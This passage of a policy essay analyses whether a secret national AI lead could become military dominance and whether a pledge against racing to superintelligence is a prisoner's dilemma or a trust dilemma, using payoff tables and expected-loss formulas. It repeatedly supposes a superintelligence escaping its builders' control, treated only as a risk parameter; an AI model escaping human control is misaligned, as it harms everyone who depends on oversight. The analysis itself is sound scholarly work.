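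The same essay suggests entirely new weapons, including a way to switch off nuclear weapons remotely. Nobody can rule out every such invention. Fearon answers that if superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no defence to plan, and no reason to trust even one's own government with it. He prefers to ask what it could not do. For example, if a general chooses an attack route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the route before the general gives the order.

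New biological weapons are easier to imagine, because AI could do much of the design. An attacker would still have to produce the weapon and protect its own population, and a disease would not stop submarines from firing. Fearon worries more about terrorists getting such weapons through AI than about states doing so.

Better planning might be the military use of AI that needs the least new equipment. Pruet and colleagues describe traps in which a move looks good at first but turns out badly several moves later. If a trap closes after eight moves, a side whose AI can reliably look ten moves ahead can avoid it, but a rival that can look only six moves ahead can't. A small improvement in planning could therefore produce a sudden military advantage. But planning depends on information, and even a very good plan can fail if it doesn't account for a submarine that nobody has found.

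### What conventional superiority could achieve

Fearon thinks that even with far better drones, ships and cyberweapons, the cheating state couldn't conquer its rival if it could not stop nuclear retaliation. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

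Winter-Levy's main example is North Korea. Its population is about 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, yet the United States can't safely invade it or make it give up its weapons. He says the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times as large as North Korea's. Even hundredfold economic growth might therefore not give a cheating state control over a nuclear-armed rival.

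The auction also suggests that a cheating state could inflict a serious loss on its rival without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would care less about Taiwan than about its own survival, so China might take the island if AI helped it destroy American bases and ships in the region. Similarly, American AI might defeat a Chinese attack on Taiwan without threatening China's existence.

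Fearon also expects AI to help defenders on land. Better sensors and more accurate weapons make it dangerous to cross open ground, which an invader must do. Cyberattacks would make every complicated operation less reliable, which might discourage both sides from starting a war. A state would not be discouraged if it could disable its enemy's military networks while protecting its own, at least until the enemy recovered.

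### How long armies take to change

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer change armies in many ways, but only after a long delay. Much of the military benefit comes indirectly, through a more productive economy. That benefit goes mainly to armed forces that can draw on a large civilian industry with experience of the technology, which a secret project does not have.

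Military organisations are also slow to adopt new tools. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an army that can't adopt AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Nuclear forces change particularly slowly. Kristensen and Korda report that the next American land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule.

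Faster design would remove only part of the delay. Suppose a new sensor network takes two years to design, one to test and three to build. If AI makes only the design work ten times as fast, the total falls from six years to 4.2. If it also halves the time for testing and building, the total falls to 2.2 years, which might be short enough to keep some secrets.

People who think an AI lead could become military dominance expect AI to speed up production too. Aschenbrenner thinks robots would run factories that build more factories, and that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. Pimpale's argument doesn't depend on robots, because so much aerospace work is done at a desk. One engineer could direct many AI agents and handle only the experiments and meetings that the agents couldn't. He notes that Anthropic is training its models on electrical engineering.

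The war in Ukraine is the best recent evidence that adoption can be fast. Ferguson writes that drone makers there now bring out new versions within weeks, because frontline units tell them directly what works. According to his figures, Ukrainian drones hit 180,000 Russian targets in May 2026, 12% more than in April. An army fighting for survival with small, cheap weapons can change much faster than the Sentinel programme suggests.

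But this speed depends on constant use in battle. China has not fought a war since 1979, and Ferguson considers its shortage of military data for training AI a serious weakness. The United States has more experience, but a secret American project could not send its newest weapons to the front without revealing them. Small drones are much easier to build than an ocean-wide sensor network or thousands of interceptors in orbit. AI-directed factories might eventually build these larger systems quickly too, but the Ukrainian evidence doesn't show that they can.

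### Hiding a weapon and using it

Some military uses of AI would be much easier to hide than others. Winter-Levy points out that a state could get far better at analysing intelligence it already collects, and its rival might see no change. But covering the ocean with sensors or building a large missile defence would be visible, so the rival would have time to respond.

| Use of AI | What a rival might notice |
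|---|---|
| Analysing existing satellite images and signals | Almost nothing |
| Hacking command systems | Nothing, unless it finds the intruder |
| Tracking submarines with new sensors | Satellite launches, ships and devices in the water |
| Missile defence | Test flights, factories and interceptors in orbit |
| A large drone fleet | Factories, purchases of parts and exercises |

A secret lead would therefore be most dangerous in intelligence analysis and hacking. But these capabilities are also hard to trust without a full test. A state could quietly check some of its AI's work, for instance by looking for a missile truck where the AI predicted it would be. That would show whether the AI was right about the trucks it had found, but not how many it had missed. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete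 certainty, and then risk the country by acting on it.

Full tests would help, but other states watch missile tests closely, so a cheating state has to choose between weapons it doesn't fully trust and tests that could reveal what it has.

A state that wants to use a secret AI lead as a threat must decide whether to reveal it. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied this problem in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), using secret American capabilities from the late Cold War. Revealing a capability may frighten a rival but also gives the rival a chance to counter it. Revealing it makes more sense if the rival would struggle to respond, or if the state has other capabilities that could replace it.

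A state can lose a military advantage when a rival learns of it. The American advantage over Soviet submarines lasted partly because Moscow did not know how well the US Navy could track them. John Walker, an American naval officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s, helped reveal this ability, and later Soviet submarines were much quieter.

Suppose the United States secretly learned to track Chinese submarines and wanted to use this to make China give up its claim to Taiwan. It could prove its ability by telling Beijing where three of the submarines were, but China might then change the submarines' routes, load more warheads onto its land-based missiles and prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack. If the United States offered no proof, China might think it was bluffing. China would have the same problem if it had secretly found a way into American command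 systems, because proving it would help the Americans find the intrusion.

The cheating state could avoid this problem by attacking without warning. It would then be starting a nuclear war relying on weapons it had never used together. American leaders did not launch such an attack even when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks this restraint could weaken because more accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. He cites an estimate that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

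A state might also be in danger if its rival merely suspects it of having an AI advantage. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government that feared a disarming strike might let lower-ranking officers launch its missiles, or order a launch as soon as its radars showed an attack. Both measures would make a first strike harder, but they would also raise the risk that a false alarm leads the government to destroy the cheating state's cities.

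## Whether the pledge is a prisoner's dilemma with unbounded losses

The last premise of the hidden-lead argument is that breaking the pledge is always the safer choice. This premise combines two claims. One is that each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, which would make the pledge a prisoner's dilemma. The other is that the loss from being cheated has no limit, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

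Whether the pledge is a prisoner's dilemma and whether its potential losses are unbounded are separate questions. Two shops that agree to keep their prices high are in a prisoner's dilemma over modest sums. A government might see no limit to the harm a cheating rival could do to it, yet have no wish to cheat a rival that kept its word, in which case the pledge would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

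Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a table of payoffs and then change the numbers one at a time. This is their first table, with state A's payoff listed first. If one state secretly breaks the pledge, it is the state that "races" alone.

| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not race** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

As in any prisoner's dilemma, racing is a dominant strategy, one that does better whatever the other side does.

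They then lower two of the payoffs. A race leaves less time for safety work, because if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Even a government that solved this problem would still face misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of power to machines. They therefore cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. The result is their third table:

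| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not race** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still weakly dominant, because it never does worse than holding back and sometimes does better. If B holds back, A gets 3 either way. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. With a 1% chance that B races, A can expect 2.98 from racing and 2.97 from holding back.

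Their fourth table removes the tie by raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and might make war less likely. A now does better by holding back if B holds back (5 against 3) and by racing if B races (1 against 0), which makes the game a trust dilemma.

Their conclusion depends heavily on this last change. Cooperation is worth 5 only if it works, and the dispute is about whether it can work between two states that suspect each other of cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. Holding back can only have that effect if the rival sees the restraint and believes it.

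In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept their opponents' assumptions and conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They argue that a superintelligence able to defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Racing therefore becomes more dangerous as the technology becomes more decisive. In their table, which lists the column player's payoff first, a state gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from a mutual race and 0 from restraint alone.

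### How much cheating a state could tolerate

In a trust dilemma, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to cheat. With the payoffs in the fourth table, and a chance *c* that the rival races, restraint is worth 5(1 − *c*) and racing is worth 3(1 − *c*) + *c*. Restraint is better if *c* is below two thirds. The same calculation for each set of payoffs gives:

| Payoffs | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Restraint is better if the chance of a racing rival is below |
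|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, first table | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never better |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, third table | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never better |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, fourth table | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89% |

Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make an agreement worthwhile. But these percentages depend on the exact payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters. If the payoff for restraint alone in their fourth table changes from 0 to −100, the order stays the same and the game is still a trust dilemma, but a state should now race unless it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 2%. So a government could accept that it faces a trust dilemma and still choose to race.

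### Temptation and fear

A state might break the pledge because it wants to win or because it is afraid of losing, and these motives depend on different things. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and *x* the chance that a state that builds one alone loses control of it. If mutual restraint is worth 0, cheating a complying rival is worth

(1 − *x*)*W* − *xD*

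which is positive only if *x* is less than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, cheating is tempting only when the chance of disaster is below 10%. If the disaster is 99 times as bad, the chance must be below 1%.

The loss from being cheated doesn't appear in this formula. However terrible falling behind would be, the fear of it gives a state no reason to cheat a rival it knows is complying. That fear matters only when the state is unsure whether its rival is complying.

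Secrecy probably makes cheating more tempting than open racing. Katzke and Futerman count war among the main dangers of a race, and expect that the United States could not hide a superintelligence project from China. If a project did stay hidden, nobody would attack it, and with no competitor close behind, its engineers could spend more time on safety. But a small secret team has fewer people to notice its mistakes. If the extra time improves safety more than the small team reduces it, two states that would face a trust dilemma in an open race could face a prisoner's dilemma over secret cheating.

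### How bad a disaster would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate where one kind of game turns into the other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, each state either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control and harms both sides. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this severe.

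A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C*. Here *W* runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. If *W* is 1, winning is worth 1, domination by the rival is worth 0, and the disaster is worth −*C*. A government that thought extinction no worse than foreign domination would then have a *C* of 0.

Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two evenly matched states, it is better to pause when the rival pauses if

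*C* > ½ × *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^−*B*) − 1

and better to pause even when the rival races if

*C* > ½ × *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (*e*^*B* − 1) − 1

where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ measures the speed gained by racing. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the two thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between the thresholds they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. The formulas give these thresholds for other assumptions:

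| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, 15% risk, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty about the technology, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk of disaster | 2.9 | 5.2 |

The first threshold falls if an AI lead is hard to convert into dominance, because the loser then keeps more, and it rises if racing becomes safer. Better safety research could therefore make states less willing to hold back, because the danger of racing is part of their reason for doing so.

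The two states' incentives differ when one is ahead. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. It would then pause once *C* was above about 1, even if its rival kept racing. The follower would race until *C* reached 3.7, because the leader's pause is its best chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values "Subversion". China would be more tempted to race today, and the United States would be if it fell behind.

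The model's "pause" is milder than a lasting ban on superintelligence, because when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, but safely. The model also has only one round, so neither state can discover that its rival has cheated or respond to it.

### Two models from RAND

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat the same choice as a trade-off between the benefit of reaching AGI first and the risks of hurrying. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at a faster pace with less effort on safety, and exactly one gets there first. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate. If the risks seem larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

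Despite the title, the result is conditional. The model also limits the loss from coming second, because the second country always gets a positive payoff from adopting the other's AGI. It can therefore support the claim that states have a motive to race, but not that the loss from coming second would be unbounded.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other because neither would gain by changing its choice alone. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

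So the models differ less than their titles suggest. In all of them, the case for restraint depends on how dangerous the governments think AI is compared with how much they want to win. That comparison can't be derived mathematically, and the governments may not make it as the modellers would.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. The evidence is weaker for governments than for the public. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party also wants to win the next election, which can favour choices that harm the country in the long run.

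### The case for distrust

Vance's remark appears in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, by Dodge and Hochberg (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They expect China to sign an AI agreement intending to break it. In their view, American courts and institutions would make the United States comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. China is also behind in the best models and chips, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader.

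They cite Germany's breach of the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms control treaties. AI would be even harder to police, they say, because the same model can go from writing a legal brief to planning a hacking campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" and want the United States to move as fast as it can while denying chips and expertise to its adversaries.

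The argument that a follower gains by slowing the leader is sound, and the Subversion case in Roussel and colleagues' model gives it some support. The example of the legal brief is a good objection to rules about how states use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on chips or training runs. Dodge and Hochberg say no one could inspect or cap computing power, but their own policy requires the United States to track the same chips well enough to stop China from getting them. They acknowledge that current export controls leak badly.

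The German case shows a failure of enforcement, not detection. As they acknowledge, the other parties knew that Germany was breaking the treaty and lacked the will to act. Better inspections would not have helped, and a pledge on AI would not help either if governments ignored the violations they found.

Their claim that only one side would cheat is harder to accept. An American company could develop a model and never release it, and the government could classify the work. Wagman (2026), a former Israeli financial regulator, treats the problem as symmetrical in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. If Beijing held its developers back while it believed that American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have a strong reason to defect. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, and that an agreement should aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the consequences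 serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give another reason for suspicion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two honest governments could disagree about which of them was ahead. But they reach the opposite conclusion to Dodge and Hochberg. A racing state might lose the race, start a war or lose control of its own AI, and they see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. The lack of public signs is reassuring about an open race, but it is weak evidence against a secret one.

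### The expected loss from being cheated

A government that can't be sure of its rival has to compare risks. Let *a* be the chance that the rival cheats, *d* the chance that the cheating proves decisive before the complying state can answer, and *L* the loss if it does. The expected loss from complying is *a* × *d* × *L*. Let *R* be the extra expected loss from racing instead. Complying is better if

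*a* × *d* × *L* < *R*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival cheats, a 5% chance that cheating would prove decisive, and a loss of 100 points if the state loses its independence. The expected loss from complying is then 0.3 × 0.05 × 100, or 1.5 points. The state should comply if racing adds a 2% chance of an equally bad disaster (*R* = 2), but should race if it adds only a 1% chance (*R* = 1).

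The chances matter as much as the size of the loss:

| Chance that the rival cheats | Decisive 1% of the time | Decisive 5% of the time | Decisive 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 3 | 12 |

*d* depends on most of the factors covered by the earlier premises. It is small if inspectors find secret projects quickly, if the lead grows slowly, if the complying state can catch up, or if its nuclear weapons still deter an attack. An analyst who believed in a rapid intelligence explosion might put *d* at 50% or more. With *a* still at 30%, the expected loss would be at least 15 points.

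*R* is easy to underestimate because it includes the added chances of war and of losing control of AI, and the chance that the rival wins the race anyway. If a race left a 5% chance that the rival came out dominant, that alone would add 5 points. We then subtract what the state expects to gain by racing, including the value of winning. An open race might also keep the two sides close enough that neither gained a decisive advantage.

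The two sides of the inequality also affect each other. A state that races makes its rival more likely to race, which raises *R*. A state that complies could still be harmed if a cheating rival loses control of its AI, so *d* should include that disaster too. Inspections can lower both *a* and *d*. If they cut *a* to 10% and *d* to 2%, the expected loss falls from 1.5 points to 0.2.

### If the loss is infinite

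If *L* is infinite, any positive chance of being cheated decisively, even one in a million, carries an infinite expected loss, which would outweigh any finite *R*. No inspection system could then make the pledge acceptable, because none could reduce that chance to exactly zero.

But racing can also end in disaster. If it adds a chance *q* of an outcome just as bad as domination, the expected losses on both sides are infinite, and comparing them gives no answer. The reasonable test is then which choice makes the terrible outcome less likely. Complying is better if

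*a* × *d* < *q*

With *a* at 30% and *d* at 5%, a state should comply if racing adds more than a 1.5% chance of an equally terrible outcome. The infinite loss no longer affects the decision, so the state has to estimate probabilities again.

An example from Katzke and Futerman fits this test. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either Chinese domination or a loss of control. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds one, even though doing so puts humanity at risk. If inspections convinced it that the chance of China building one was 5%, it would hold back. A Chinese government with the same beliefs about the United States would reason the same way.

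If extinction is *k* times as bad as domination, rather than equally bad, the test changes again, and complying is better when *a* × *d* < *k* × *q*. With *k* at 10, complying is better if racing adds more than a 0.15% chance of extinction, and with *k* at one half, that threshold rises to 3%.

People have taken both positions. During the Second World War, some physicists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who helped lead the bomb project, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". In the Cold War, others said "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that the same attitude could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

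Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but they leave this out of their tables. Including it would strengthen their case. A government that treated extinction as infinitely bad and domination as only finitely bad would have to refuse to race if racing increased the risk of extinction at all. An infinite loss can therefore justify either racing or refusing to race, depending on which outcome is treated as infinitely bad.

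### What "unbounded" means

A loss is unbounded if it has no upper limit. Even if every possible loss is finite, the average loss can be infinite. Suppose the loss is 100 points with probability one half, 200 with probability one quarter, 400 with probability one eighth, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 50 points to the average, so the sum grows without limit.

A ceiling on the loss, even a very high one, changes the answer a great deal. If the loss could never exceed 51,200 points, the average would be only 550. A government that accepted this figure could compare it in the usual way with the risks of racing. With *a* × *d* at 1.5%, the expected loss from complying would be about 8 points.

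"Unbounded" can also describe a priority rather than a quantity. A government might hold that no amount of money, safety or goodwill could compensate for losing its independence. Katzke and Futerman make a similar assumption, common in the study of international relations, that a state cares above all about survival and counts being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case. They add that human extinction is also a worst case, since no state would survive it. A government with this priority should therefore choose whichever policy is less likely to end its existence, which again means comparing *a* × *d* with *q*.

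### Is the loss of sovereignty finite?

Countries have lost their independence and later regained it. Poland disappeared from the map in 1795 and returned in 1918. The Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states in 1940, and they became independent again in 1991. Japan was under foreign occupation for less than seven years after 1945 and then became rich and democratic. These losses were all finite, though they varied enormously and some involved millions of deaths.

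AI might make foreign rule last much longer. A government with automated surveillance and robot soldiers would not need many willing supporters, and the robots would not change sides in a revolution. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but accept that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last.

Suppose a country loses one point for each year of foreign domination. If the domination has a 2% chance of ending each year, it lasts 50 years on average, and the expected loss is 50 points. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is 1,000 points. If domination can never end, the total loss has no limit, unless the government gives less weight to the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the loss from even permanent domination would be only about 33 points. Many philosophers think it is wrong to discount the welfare of future people, but governments routinely do it when deciding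 whether to build a dam or a railway.

Permanence is therefore the best reason to call the loss unbounded, but it has to be assumed in addition to a decisive advantage. For the loss to be permanent, the winner would have to stay united, keep control of its own AI and prevent every later rival from catching up. The winner might also choose to leave the loser largely alone, though the loser could not count on that.

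Governments' behaviour suggests that they treat the loss as very large but finite, or at least that they compare probabilities. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. Each left its cities exposed to a country it deeply distrusted, because both thought a race to build defences would be more dangerous. Neither could have signed if it had considered only the infinite loss from being cheated.

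A believer in the hidden-lead argument can answer that cheating on the 1972 treaty would rarely have been decisive, because a missile defence takes years to build and is hard to hide. This is a correct argument about *d*. To reject an AI pledge on these grounds, a government has to show that *d* is high, which it can't do by pointing to an unbounded *L*.

### Punishing a cheat who stays hidden

The usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is to punish cheating in later rounds. The United States did something like this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned an entire class of land-based missiles. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty and began to test its own missiles of that class. The response was slow, but there was time for it because the new missile had not given Russia control of the United States.

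Secrecy weakens this remedy, and the payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first table can show how much. Suppose each round lasts a year. A state gets 3 points a year while both states comply, 4 a year while it cheats undetected, and 2 a year after it is caught and both states race. Let δ be the number of points this year that a state values as much as one point next year.

If the rival always catches cheating after one year, a state should comply when δ is at least 0.5. If the rival has only a chance *m* of catching it each year, δ must be at least 1/(1 + *m*). When *m* is 10%, the minimum δ is 0.91, so only a patient government would comply.

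The hidden-lead argument adds the possibility that the cheating state wins outright. Suppose that each year it avoids detection, it has a chance *w* of gaining a decisive advantage, after which it gets 4 a year forever and nobody can punish it. It should now comply only if

δ ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + *m* − (1 − *m*)*w*)

The table shows how patient a government must be before the threat of punishment keeps it honest.

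| Chance of being caught each year | Cheating never decisive | 5% chance a year of winning outright | 20% chance a year of winning outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.95 | No δ is high enough |

In the bottom right corner, the cheating state has a 10% chance of being caught each year and an 18% chance of escaping detection and winning. Patience doesn't help deter cheating, because a patient government also cares more about the permanent rewards of victory. With these payoffs, punishment doesn't deter cheating at all once the state is at least as likely to win in a given year as to be caught.

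The exact limit depends on the payoffs. Here, winning outright (4) is better than mutual restraint (3) by the same amount that mutual restraint is better than a race (2). A government that feared an AI race more would need less patience to comply. The model is also too optimistic in assuming that a state caught cheating loses its head start and that the two states then race as equals. In reality, the cheating state would keep whatever lead it had built, so the punishment would hurt it less.

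A government may also be less patient than the country it governs. If a president with two years left in office cares little about what happens afterwards, a punishment that arrives in five years will not deter them much. A leader who expects to rule for decades may be more patient, but would also expect to enjoy the rewards of cheating successfully.

Secrecy does less damage if the game is a trust dilemma. A state that prefers mutual restraint to winning has no motive to cheat, even if nobody could catch it. But it can't prove this to its rival, which has to guess what happens inside its facilities. Inspections help by letting such a state show that it is honest.

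If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the pledge has to keep *w* below *m* in every period between checks. More frequent inspections would help, because a cheating state would have less time to win before the next one. A pledge that let both sides keep advancing slowly would also help, because a cheating state would then need longer to get far enough ahead.
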